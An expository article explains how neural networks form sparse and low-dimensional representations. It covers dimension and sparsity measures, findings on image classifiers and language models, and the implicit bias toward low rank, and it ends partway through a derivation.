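# Sparsity and low-dimensional representations as an explanation of how neural networks compress their inputs

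## What does it mean to say that a network compresses its inputs?

An artificial neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a series of layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and multiplies the list by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights. It then adds an offset to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each position in the new list is a neuron, or unit, and the number there is its activation. The list of activations that an input produces at a layer is the network's *representation* of the input at that layer, so a layer of 768 neurons represents every input as a point in a 768-dimensional space. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs on a set of examples come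 close to the desired ones, usually without anyone specifying what the representations in the middle layers should look like.

Researchers who examine those middle layers often find that the activations vary in far fewer ways than the number of coordinates allows. *Twins* (2026) reports a typical case, in which the image features of SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, have 768 coordinates but an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 15. This means that about 15 numbers would be enough to describe where a point lies relative to its neighbours.

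Findings like these have encouraged an explanation of both how networks succeed and how they fail. Natural data have few degrees of freedom, and each input has only a few of the properties it could have. Training exploits this by producing representations that vary along few directions, or that use few active features per input, where a *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, usually modelled as a direction in the space of activations. But the training data do not directly constrain the network's behaviour in regions they do not cover, so its outputs there are unreliable. If this explanation is right, the same weakness causes networks to mislabel unfamiliar pictures confidently and lets tiny deliberate changes to an input fool them.

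People call a representation compressed when it uses few directions or when it has few active features, but these are different properties. They often also use "compression" for a third property, the loss of information about the input.

### Directions, activity and information

If a thousand photographs of a motionless face differ only in the position of a lamp moving around it, the two angles that specify the lamp's position determine each picture, however many pixels it has. The set of photographs therefore has two degrees of freedom. Similarly, a *low-dimensional representation* is a set of activation vectors that varies along far fewer directions than the layer has neurons.

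A supermarket might sell ten thousand products, while any one receipt might list twenty. Written as a list of ten thousand quantities, a receipt is almost all zeros, yet across all customers the receipts vary in thousands of ways. In a *sparse representation*, each input likewise activates only a few of the available neurons or features. Sparsity is a property of each vector and can be measured on a single input, whereas low dimension is a property of a whole collection of vectors.

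Compression can mean losing information, so that the representation no longer determines the input. Information theorists measure this with *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Information loss can happen with or without sparsity or low dimensionality. If a network assigned each of a hundred receipts its own point on a line, the representation would be one-dimensional but would still distinguish all the receipts.

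Sparsity can describe a network's weights or its activations, and much of the engineering literature on "sparse networks" concerns weights. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) trace both lines of work in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*. Engineers who prune a network delete weights to save memory and computing time, often without hurting performance. Researchers who study activation sparsity count how many neurons respond to a given input, and have found that only a small fraction respond in parts of large language models that nobody designed to be sparse.

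Sparse weights don't imply sparse activations, and sparse activations don't imply sparse weights. A weight matrix with one nonzero number in each row and column only rescales and reorders its input, so if every input value is nonzero, every output value is too. A matrix with no zeros, followed by large negative biases and a ReLU, can leave nearly every neuron inactive. The fact that a network still works after its weights are pruned is therefore not evidence that its representations are sparse.

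### Measuring dimension

The oldest measure is *rank*, the number of linearly independent directions in which the representations of many inputs vary around their average. Rank is exact but nearly useless on real activations, because a little noise in every direction makes it as large as the layer allows.

A better measure weighs each direction by how much happens along it. For $N$ representations $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with mean $\bar{x}$, the covariance matrix is

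$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^{\top}.$$

Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in activation space, and the matching eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ are the variances of the data along them. The *participation ratio* is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

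*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses this formula and gives its range, from 1 when all the variance lies along one direction to $D$ when all $D$ directions have equal variance.

A layer with eigenvalues 4, 4, 1 and 1 has a participation ratio of (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)² / (16 + 16 + 1 + 1) = 100/34, or about 2.9. The two strong directions count for about two, and the two weak ones together count for roughly one more. If the weak eigenvalues fell to 0.01 each, the participation ratio would drop to 2.01, while the rank would stay at 4.

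Two papers can correctly report different "effective dimensions" for the same activations, because the same formula is used under several names and with different inputs. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) applies it to the singular values of the centred data, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. In the example these are 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the result is 36/10, or 3.6. Taking square roots narrows the gap between strong and weak directions, so this version never gives a lower dimension than the eigenvalue version and usually gives a higher one.

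The participation ratio also doesn't account for curvature in the data. Points spread evenly around a circle have equal variance in two directions, so their participation ratio is 2, even though one number, the angle, is enough to locate each point. The *intrinsic dimension* of a data set is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a small region of it, even if the data set is curved, and for the circle it is 1.

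Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, showed how to estimate it from two distances per point. Let $r_1$ be the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour, $r_2$ the distance to its second nearest, and $\mu = r_2/r_1$. Suppose the points have roughly constant density in that small neighbourhood. Then the volume of the ball that reaches out to the first neighbour and the volume of the shell between the first and the second are independent draws from the same exponential distribution. Volume in $d$ dimensions grows as $r^d$, so the shell is $\mu^d - 1$ times as large as the ball. The density cancels out of this ratio, which leaves a distribution that depends on $d$ alone:

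$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\frac{\log(1-F(\mu))}{\log \mu}.$$

Here $F(\mu)$ is the probability that the ratio is no larger than $\mu$. The probability that the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first is $2^{-d}$, which is one in four on a plane and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. In high dimensions, the two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away.

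We first compute all pairwise distances, find $\mu$ for every point, and sort the values of $\mu$. We then estimate $F$ at the $i$-th smallest value as $i/N$, plot $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log\mu$, and fit a straight line through the origin. The slope of this line is the *two-nearest-neighbour estimate*.

Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 2.01 for 2,500 points from a Swiss roll (a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space) and 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube whose opposite faces they joined to remove the edges. Their estimate for a 20-dimensional cloud with extreme outliers was 6.05, which is badly wrong, but it rose to 22.16 when they dropped the tenth of the points with the largest ratios.

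Noise is a more serious problem, because it makes the estimated dimension depend on scale. Facco and colleagues spread 50,000 points over a plane and added slight noise in twenty other directions. In subsamples of about 1,000 points, the estimate settled at 2. With more points, neighbours were close enough together for the noise to matter, and the estimate rose. They recommend looking for a range of sample sizes over which the estimate holds steady. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to more distant neighbours, and its estimators are less sensitive to noise than the original.

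The method can overestimate or underestimate the dimension. Facco and colleagues report overestimates on Gaussian clouds and on cubes with hard edges, while Hadfield found underestimates on synthetic data of known dimension. Salvatore and colleagues treat their two-nearest-neighbour figures as lower bounds, because the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the dimension.

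The participation ratio and the two-nearest-neighbour estimate can differ on the same data because they measure it at different scales. Hadfield illustrates this with 1,000 points in a plane, for which the singular-value version of the participation ratio is 1.514 and the two-nearest-neighbour estimate is 1.942. A long thin cloud of points looks like a line from afar but like a plane from close up, so Hadfield suggests thinking of the participation ratio as a global measure and the two-nearest-neighbour estimate as a local one.

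### Measuring sparsity

The simplest measure of sparsity is the number of nonzero entries in a vector, written $\|h\|_0$. Like rank, it counts a tiny value as much as a large one. For this reason, Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, call it completely inappropriate when there is noise. Activations stored as floating-point numbers are also rarely exactly zero, unless a function such as ReLU makes them so. The working idea is therefore that a vector is sparse when a few entries hold most of its *energy*, the sum of the squared entries.

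*Top-k Energy*, the main measure in the work of Jin and colleagues, turns that idea into a fraction. Pick the largest $k$ percent of the entries by absolute value, and divide their energy by the energy of the whole vector. *Hoyer sparsity* avoids the choice of $k$. For a vector $h$ with $d$ entries,

$$\mathrm{Hoyer}(h) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \|h\|_1/\|h\|_2}{\sqrt{d}-1},$$

where $\|h\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\|h\|_2$ the square root of the energy. It is 0 when all entries have the same size and 1 when a single entry is nonzero.

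If a layer of sixteen neurons has one with activation 3, seven with activation 1, and eight with activation 0, its count of nonzero entries is 8. The energy, or sum of squares, is 9 + 7 = 16, and the four largest entries (the top 25 percent) hold 9 + 3 = 12 of it, so Top-25% Energy is 0.75. The absolute values sum to 10 and the square root of the energy is 4, so Hoyer sparsity is (4 − 2.5)/3 = 0.5. If noise raises the eight zero activations to 0.01, the count doubles to 16, but Top-25% Energy stays at 0.75 to two decimals and Hoyer sparsity falls only to 0.49.

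Intermediate values on these scales are easy to overinterpret. A long vector of independent Gaussian noise is not sparse, but it has about 44 percent of its energy in the top tenth of its entries and a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.2. Hoyer sparsity also depends on width, so comparisons between layers of different widths need some care. Joining the sixteen-neuron example to an exact copy of itself lowers its Hoyer sparsity from 0.5 to about 0.46. Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures against six requirements, one of which is that such copying should leave sparsity unchanged. Only the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, met all six.

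The "effective rank" in the paper by Jin and colleagues measures how evenly the energy of a *single* vector is spread over its entries, so a low value means that the vector is sparse. It is unrelated to the rank of a set of representations, and a low value does not mean that the layer is low-dimensional.

### Why sparse and low-dimensional come apart

Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and receives 100 equally likely inputs, each of which activates a different neuron with strength 1 and no others. The resulting activation vectors are *one-hot*. Each is as sparse as a nonzero vector can be, but together they vary in almost every available direction. The entries of every vector sum to 1, so the variance along the direction $(1, \dots, 1)$ is zero. The variance along each of the 99 directions perpendicular to it is 0.01. The participation ratio is therefore $(99 \times 0.01)^2 / (99 \times 0.01^2)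 = 99$.

In the opposite case, every input produces some nonzero multiple of $(1, \dots, 1)$. On each input, all 100 neurons are equally active, but the points lie on one line, so the participation ratio is 1.

Rotating the whole cloud of points about the origin can remove all sparsity without changing either estimate of dimension. Rotation preserves the eigenvalues, and therefore the participation ratio, as well as the distances that the two-nearest-neighbour method uses. Yet a suitable rotation turns the hundred one-hot vectors into vectors whose entries are all 0.1 or −0.1.

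| Set of vectors in 100 dimensions | Nonzero entries in each | Top-10% Energy | Hoyer sparsity | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot vectors | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 99 |
| One-hot vectors after the rotation | 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 99 |
| Nonzero multiples of (1, …, 1) | 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nonzero multiples of (1, 0, …, 0) | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |

All four combinations occur. In the example of the rotated vectors, every neuron is active, yet each input uses only one of a hundred perpendicular directions, so an input can have few active features without having few active neurons. Anyone who measures sparsity therefore has to specify which directions they are counting. These directions need not be perpendicular, since a layer may represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*. A list of the features is then longer than the list of neurons, even if few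 features are active at once.

Sparsity and low dimensionality are easy to conflate because they are mathematically related. *Low Rank Optimization for Efficient Deep Learning* (2023) shows that a measure of sparsity, applied to the singular values of a matrix, becomes a measure of low rank. The participation ratio is an example. It is the square of $\|\lambda\|_1/\|\lambda\|_2$, the ratio used in Hoyer sparsity, with eigenvalues in place of activations. A low-dimensional representation therefore has a sparse list of variances, but this list describes the whole data set and doesn't determine how many neurons respond to any one input.

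### The manifold hypothesis, and inputs that depart from the data

A *manifold* is a set that looks like ordinary flat space close up, as a small patch of a rolled-up sheet looks like a plane. The *manifold hypothesis* is that natural high-dimensional data lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension, called the *data manifold*. For example, hardly any of the possible grids of coloured pixels are photographs, and one can often change a photograph gradually, such as by moving the lamp or turning the subject's head, and still have a photograph.

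Measurements fit the hypothesis well. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. For the images of a single class, Salvatore and colleagues estimated about 10 dimensions using the participation ratio and about 20 using the two-nearest-neighbour method. They also report roughly 20 dimensions per class for ImageNet, whose images they describe with 150,528 numbers.

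The manifold hypothesis is still an assumption. Facco and colleagues say that several methods of data analysis rely on it, and Hadfield describes it as a hypothesis that many real data sets bear out. Dimension estimators can't confirm it alone, because they return a number for almost any cloud of points, whether or not the cloud resembles a manifold. The estimate of 20 for CIFAR-10 could easily be too low, because the dataset has only 6,000 images per class, and even two points along each of 20 dimensions would require $2^{20}$, or about a million. Whether data lie "near" a manifold also depends on the scale, as the noisy plane shows. The other half of the explanation, that only a few properties are present in each input, is a separate claim about natural data. It could be true of data with many degrees of freedom, like the supermarket receipts.

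If the data do lie near such a manifold, an input can be unusual in different ways that people often confuse. An *off-manifold input* lies away from the data manifold. Salvatore and colleagues made such inputs by starting with an image of random noise and repeatedly nudging its pixels to raise a network's probability for "cat" until it passed 90 percent. The results still look like noise to people.

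An *out-of-distribution input* comes from a different distribution than the training data. For a network trained only on images of animals, a sharp photograph of a truck is out of distribution, even though it lies on the manifold of natural images. The noise "cat" lies off that manifold and is out of distribution for any network trained on photographs. Out-of-distribution inputs can therefore lie on or off the manifold.

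To make an *adversarial example*, someone takes an ordinary input $x$ that has a correct label and searches for a small perturbation $\delta$ that makes the network assign $x + \delta$ to a wrong class. The size of $\delta$ must stay within a limit $\epsilon$. A common limit for CIFAR-10 allows each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to change by at most 8/255. If a network labels a photograph of a dog "cat" after such a change, while people still see the same dog, the changed photograph is an adversarial example. The noise "cat" also came from a deliberate search, but it is not an adversarial example in this sense because it has no correct label.

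This definition leaves open whether the altered dog image lies off the manifold. A *random* perturbation would move the image almost straight off it. The image can change in 3,072 independent directions, and only about 20 of them run along the manifold, so on average only about 0.7 percent of the perturbation's squared length would lie along it. But adversarial perturbations are found by search, so experiments are needed to determine whether they also move the image off the manifold.

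## How low-dimensional are the representations of trained networks?

The representations near the output of a trained image classifier usually have an estimated intrinsic dimension of between 10 and 25, even though the layers there have hundreds or thousands of neurons. In *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018) estimated 16 dimensions for the 512-number representations of SphereFace, a face-recognition network, and 19 for those of a ResNet, a common type of image classifier. They then trained another network to map the ResNet representations into 19 dimensions. Accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, dropped from 83.4 to 77.0 percent, so 19 numbers can hold most of the information used for classification. Accuracy may have dropped because the estimate was too low or because the second network didn't find the best mapping.

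### Layer by layer in image classifiers

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, measured the dimension of representations in fourteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, eight VGG networks and five ResNets. They computed the two-nearest-neighbour estimate at selected layers, separately for each of ImageNet's seven largest categories, using 500 images per category. In the VGG networks and ResNets, the estimate rose to between 100 and 120 about 20 to 40 percent of the way through the network, then fell to roughly 10 at the output. Ten is about the number of yes-or-no values needed to tell ImageNet's 1,000 classes apart, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

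They also measured the last hidden layer, just before the output, using about 2,000 images from all the categories. The estimated dimension was about 12 for ResNet-152, which has 2,048 neurons in that layer, and about 25 for AlexNet, which has 4,096.

Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, found the same rise and fall in two smaller networks, one classifying Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and the other CIFAR-10. They used a nearest-neighbour estimate and a more global one. For the global estimate, they measured distances along the data set by hopping between neighbouring points, then found the dimension of sphere that would produce similar distances. Both estimates were on the order of ten. When they doubled the number of neurons in the intermediate layers of the Fashion-MNIST network,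 the estimates hardly changed, so the number of neurons doesn't seem to determine how many dimensions a network uses.

### What training contributes

To test whether the low dimension comes from training, Ansuini and colleagues repeated the measurement on a VGG-16 network with random weights. The estimated dimension was low and nearly constant from the first layer to the last. Training raised it in the middle layers and lowered it in the last hidden layer.

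They also trained a small network on MNIST images of handwritten digits with randomly shuffled labels. The network memorized every label, but the estimated dimension of its representations grew through the second half of the network and came close to the maximum that the ten output neurons allow. With correct labels, the same network ended at a low dimension. So fitting the training data is not enough to produce the fall in dimension in the later layers.

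The early rise is harder to attribute to training, because the evidence from untrained networks conflicts. In the untrained ResNet that Recanatesi and colleagues examined, the nearest-neighbour estimate rose through nearly the whole network rather than staying flat. Training raised this estimate slightly in the early layers and lowered it considerably in the final ones. In the same ResNet, however, training raised the global estimate at every layer. Even the claim that training reduces the dimension of late layers therefore depends somewhat on the scale of measurement.

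*Learning to Compress* (Patel and Shwartz Ziv, 2024) measures a layer's *local rank*, which is computed without using distances between data points. Local rank is the number of independent directions in which a tiny change to the input changes the layer's values by more than some threshold, averaged over the data. In a three-layer network trained on Gaussian data and a four-layer network trained on MNIST, the local rank of every layer dropped late in training. This is compatible with a rise in the nearest-neighbour estimate in early layers, because local rank counts every direction in pixel space, including directions in which real images never vary. A network can become insensitive to many of those directions while spreading real images out along more of the others.

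### Can a layer add dimensions?

The early rise poses a mathematical problem. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) turned it into a general objection to these measurements. A function is *Lipschitz* if it never increases the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor $L$. Nearly all common network layers have this property. Standard self-attention, which language models use to combine information from different words, has it when its inputs are bounded.

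Suppose the data are $d$-dimensional around a point $x$. The share of the data within a small distance $r$ of $x$, written $\mu(B(x,r))$, then shrinks like $r^d$ as $r$ goes to zero. A Lipschitz layer $f$ sends all of these points to within $Lr$ of $f(x)$. If $\nu$ denotes shares of the data after the layer,

$$\nu(B(f(x), Lr)) \;\geq\; \mu(B(x,r)) \;\sim\; r^d.$$

The share of the data within distance $r$ of $f(x)$ can't shrink faster than $r^d$, so the dimension there is at most $d$. The dimension can therefore stay the same or fall from one layer to the next, but it can never rise. Yet Recanatesi and colleagues found that ReLU, which is Lipschitz, multiplied the estimated dimension by about 1.16 on average. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the layer-by-layer estimates carry no information about the true dimension, not even whether it is rising or falling.

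An experiment by Ansuini and colleagues helps explain what the estimates measure. In their small MNIST network, the estimated dimension had not risen in the early layers. They then added a random amount of brightness to each digit image, the same for every pixel in an image but varying widely between images. The estimated dimension of the input fell from about 13 to about 3, even though the added brightness doesn't remove any of the differences between the digits. A network trained on these images still reached about 98 percent accuracy, and its estimated dimension now rose in the early layers before falling.

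The extra brightness stretches the data into a long thin cloud, which looks almost like a line unless the sample is huge. When the early layers remove the differences in brightness, the other dimensions become visible again. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives the same explanation, noting that the measured dimension drops to one if one coordinate is multiplied by a large enough factor. For that paper's synthetic data, the estimate fell steadily with depth, without an early rise.

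The theorem concerns the limit of infinitely small neighbourhoods, but the measurements use 500 images, so neighbours are far apart. The estimate reflects how many directions vary noticeably at that distance, and a layer can change that number just by stretching some directions and shrinking others. The late fall in the estimate is good evidence that the last layers vary noticeably in few directions, but the other directions may still be there, shrunk to less than the typical distance between neighbours.

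The height of the early peak is also very uncertain. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points from balls of known dimension and found that nearest-neighbour methods underestimate the dimension more severely as it grows. The number of coordinates in the surrounding space made little difference. Ansuini and colleagues treat any value above about 20 as a lower bound, so their peak of 100 to 120 could be far too low. Their figures for the last hidden layer are mostly below 20 and are more reliable.

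### Language models

Researchers have since estimated the dimension of representations in transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani et al., 2023) and *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng et al., 2025). Cheng and colleagues interpret a stretch of layers with high estimated dimension as the place where the model forms abstractions.

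A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one representation per token at each layer, so researchers must choose which vectors to compare. Like Cheng and colleagues, Schulte and Rügamer used only the last token of each prompt, since its representation can draw on the whole text. They ran 10,000 prompts from a standard text collection through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and used a version of the nearest-neighbour method that also compares more distant neighbours.

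In all three models, the estimate rose in the early layers, as in image classifiers. It then declined slightly, whereas in the image classifiers it ended at about a tenth of its peak. The difference makes sense if, as Schulte and Rügamer suggest, a language model has to keep prompts distinct to predict how each one continues. An image classifier, by contrast, can treat all pictures of dogs alike.

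The layers of these language models all have the same width, 4,096, so width can't explain the rise. Schulte and Rügamer traced it to the distances to near and far neighbours, which grow by similar *amounts* in the early layers, pushing their ratios towards one. One form of the two-nearest-neighbour estimate is 1 divided by the average of $\log(r_2/r_1)$. If every point had its two nearest neighbours at distances 1 and 2, the estimate would be $1/\log 2$, or about 1.4. If both distances grew by 8, to 9 and 10, it would be $1/\log(10/9)$, or about 9.5. Multiplying both distances by the same factor would leave the estimate unchanged. The representations also get longer with depth in these models, but that can't raise the estimate unless it also brings the ratios closer to one.

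They found that another quantity rises and falls with the estimate in much the same way. Let $p_i$ be the share of the total variance that lies along the $i$-th eigenvector of the covariance matrix. The *von Neumann entropy*,

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

is high when the variance spreads over many directions and low when a few directions hold most of it. Skean and colleagues had used measures of this kind in *Layer by Layer* (2025), and had also found distinctive patterns across the layers of different architectures. The participation ratio is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$ in the same notation, so the two are close relatives. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 4, 4, 1 and 1, where the participation ratio is 2.9, $e^S$ is 3.3. No theorem prevents a layer from spreading variance more evenly, so Schulte and Rügamer propose to read the rise and fall of the estimates as a change in how variance is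 distributed.

### Do token embeddings form a manifold?

Before its first layer, a language model looks up a fixed vector for each token, called its *embedding*. A vocabulary is finite, so the embeddings form a finite set of points, which has dimension zero. Schulte and Rügamer extend this argument to the later layers. There are only countably many finite prompts, and a deterministic model maps each one to one representation per token. The set of all possible representations at any layer is therefore countable and also has dimension zero.

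Taken literally, this argument would also apply to digital images, because there are only finitely many ways to fill a grid with 8-bit colour values. Schulte and Rügamer reply that pixels approximate light, which varies continuously, whereas nothing lies halfway between two words. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on what the vectors stand for and not just on how many there are. The argument also leaves open whether the points look like samples from a smooth surface at the scale of their typical spacing, which is what most users of the manifold hypothesis care about. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025), Robinson, Dey and Chiang dispute even that the hypothesis describes token embeddings well.

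### Few coordinates, many directions

In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, Ansuini and colleagues needed about 200 perpendicular directions to account for 90 percent of the variance, while the nearest-neighbour estimate was about 18. A simple curve shows how large the gap can get. Let $t$ run once around a circle, and map it to

$$(\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t, \dots, \cos 100t, \sin 100t).$$

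Like the circle, this curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1. But its 200 coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so its participation ratio is 200, compared with 2 for the circle.

Ansuini and colleagues checked that the gap in VGG-16 was not an artefact of their estimator. They generated a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance matrix as the real representations and applied the nearest-neighbour method to it. The estimate was far higher than for the real representations, and it kept growing with the number of points, whereas the real one was stable. The proposal to interpret the estimates as a measure of how variance is distributed is therefore only partly supported, because two sets of points can have identical variance along every direction and very different nearest-neighbour estimates. Entropy may track how the estimates change from layer to layer, but it can't explain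 why they are low.

Ansuini and colleagues take the gap as evidence that the representations lie on curved manifolds, but separate clusters could also produce it. If each class filled its own small flat patch and the patches pointed in different directions, the representations would vary in many directions overall, yet the neighbourhood of each point would be low-dimensional without any curvature.

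### Does a lower dimension mean better generalization?

Across the fourteen networks that Ansuini and colleagues studied, those with a lower estimated dimension in the last hidden layer tended to make fewer errors on new images, with a correlation of 0.94 between dimension and error. Among the ResNets alone the correlation was 0.99, although there were only five of them. The fourteen networks differ in depth and design, and a better design might produce both higher accuracy and lower dimension without one causing the other. When the researchers trained a single VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, the dimension of its last hidden layer fell at first and then slowly rose, without much overfitting.

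In regression, where a network outputs continuous quantities instead of a class label, compression can do harm. In *Geometric Properties of Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the torques that an expert controller applied to the joints of simulated robots. They compared the estimated dimension of the last-layer features, $ID_H$, with that of the targets, $ID_Y$. $ID_Y$ was 1.83 for a two-jointed arm and 7.29 for the eight torques of a four-legged robot. They varied the architecture and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and found that stronger weight decay lowered $ID_H$.

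Networks with $ID_H$ below $ID_Y$ did badly on both the training data and new data. With few or noisy examples, the error on new data was lowest when $ID_H$ was about equal to $ID_Y$, and higher values led to overfitting. With plenty of clean data, the error kept falling as $ID_H$ increased past $ID_Y$.

Andriopoulos and colleagues explain the threshold with a theorem from differential geometry: a smooth map can't take a lower-dimensional manifold onto the whole of a higher-dimensional one. For example, a smooth curve can't pass through every point of a square. So if the features have too few dimensions, the network can't produce some of the targets. But the theorem doesn't determine how large the error must be, since a tightly wound curve can pass close to every point of the square. Weight decay also complicates the comparison, because it makes a network fit its training data less closely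 regardless of the dimension. The experiments show that over-compressed networks perform poorly, but not how much of the poor performance is due to the low dimension itself.

Classification has no such threshold because the targets are a finite set of labels. A network can map every image of a class to nearly the same point (a state called neural collapse) and still give the right answer. How far a network can compress its inputs without losing accuracy therefore depends on how much the required outputs vary.

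### Does a network use the shape?

A researcher might find a low-dimensional curve in a network's activations even if the rest of the network didn't use it. To rule this out, the researcher has to move the activations along the curve and check whether the output changes accordingly. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, describes such a test of its own in *The World Inside Neural Networks*. It trained a small model to predict the next image of a simulated car in a valley, given the current state and a push to the left or right. The embeddings of images with the car in different positions formed a curve, with nearby positions next to each other.

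The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the string and replaced the model's activations with successive points along the curve. In the predicted images, the car moved smoothly up and down the hill. This is better evidence that the model uses the curve to represent position than any estimate of dimension would be, because moving along the curve changed the output as expected. But it is one demonstration without reported error rates, in a toy world where position is a single number by design, so we can't infer from it how often larger models work this way.

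The researchers also tried the more common way of steering a model, which is to move the activations in a straight line from one position to another. Because the string is curved, the straight line leaves it. The predicted image often became garbled along the way, and where the line crossed another part of the string, the car jumped to the position represented there.

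## Why does training favour low-rank representations?

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit the examples in infinitely many ways, many of which involve no compression. If trained networks still end up with low-dimensional late layers, training must favour such solutions over others that fit equally well. Researchers call this kind of preference an *implicit bias*, and have traced this one to penalties on large weights, small starting weights, the classification objective and the flatness of the solution.

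Most of the proofs concern the rank of weight matrices, not of representations. The two are connected because a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, and if $W$ has rank $k$, the products vary along at most $k$ directions. But the ReLU that follows can increase the number of directions. A low-dimensional representation also doesn't require a low-rank $W$, since a full-rank matrix produces a low-dimensional output if its input is low-dimensional.

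### Weight decay in deep linear networks

*Weight decay* adds the sum of all squared weights, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, to the training loss. Its effect depends on the network's depth, which is easiest to see in a linear network (one without ReLUs). A linear network with $L$ layers multiplies its input by the matrix $A = W_L \cdots W_1$. The *singular values* $s_1, s_2, \dots$ of $A$ are the factors by which $A$ stretches a set of perpendicular input directions, and the rank of $A$ is the number of nonzero singular values.

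Suppose that each layer had a single weight and that the product of the weights had to be $s$. The sum of their squares is smallest when every weight equals $s^{1/L}$, and it is then $L s^{2/L}$. The same holds along each singular direction of a matrix, so the smallest total squared weight that produces $A$ is

$$R(A; L) = L \sum_i s_i^{2/L}.$$

Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, credits this formula to Dai and colleagues. A matrix with singular values (1, 1) and one with singular values (1.414, 0) have the same Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), so in a one-layer network the formula gives both a penalty of 2. With two layers, the penalty is 4 for the rank-2 matrix and 2.83 for the rank-1 matrix. With ten layers, the penalties are 20 and 10.7.

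As $L$ grows, $s^{2/L}$ approaches 1 for every nonzero $s$, so the penalty per layer approaches the rank. In a very deep network, making a nonzero singular value larger barely changes the penalty, but each additional nonzero singular value adds about one unit per layer.

The architecture determines whether the penalty favours low rank or sparsity. In a *diagonal* linear network, where each layer multiplies each coordinate by a separate weight, the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. The penalty is then $L\sum_i |w_i|^{2/L}$, where the $w_i$ are the weights in the sum, so it favours functions that use few of the inputs.

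Jacot notes that the same cost describes the bias of networks trained without weight decay on losses such as cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. However, as Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, the underlying theorem shows only that the direction of the weights converges to a stationary point, not necessarily the minimum, of the problem of classifying every example by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights.

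### The bottleneck rank of a nonlinear function

To extend the argument to networks with ReLUs, we need a notion of rank for nonlinear functions. Jacot defines the *bottleneck rank* of a function $f$ as the smallest $k$ for which $f$ can be split into a function that outputs $k$ numbers and another that computes the final output from those numbers alone. A function that takes a thousand pixels as input but depends only on their average brightness has bottleneck rank 1.

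The *Jacobian rank* is a local alternative. At each input, count the independent directions in which a tiny change to the input changes the output; the Jacobian rank is the largest such count over all inputs. The function that returns each point on a circle unchanged has Jacobian rank 1 but bottleneck rank 2, because any continuous function from a circle to a line sends at least two points to the same place.

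Let $R(f; L)$ be the smallest total squared weight with which an $L$-layer network computes $f$. Jacot proves that

$$\mathrm{Rank}_J(f) \;\leq\; \lim_{L\to\infty} \frac{R(f;L)}{L} \;\leq\; \mathrm{Rank}_{BN}(f).$$

The theorem covers sufficiently wide, fully connected networks with ReLU or a similar activation function, on a bounded set of inputs. The upper bound comes from constructing a network whose first few layers reduce the input to $k$ numbers and whose last few layers compute the output. The layers in between copy the $k$ numbers, and each adds $k$ to the cost. When the network is very deep, these copying layers account for nearly all of the cost.

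However, low rank is not always desirable. A function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite training set by sending the inputs to distinct points on a line and then bending the line through all the targets. Jacot proves that in a deep enough network, the solution with the lowest regularized loss has approximately rank 1, even if the function that generated the data has a higher rank. A linear network avoids this problem because it generally can't fit the data if its rank is too low.

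The counterweight is that such a line has to bend a lot. Jacot, in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023), expands the cost for large depth:

$$R(f; L) = L\,R^{(0)}(f) + R^{(1)}(f) + O(1/L).$$

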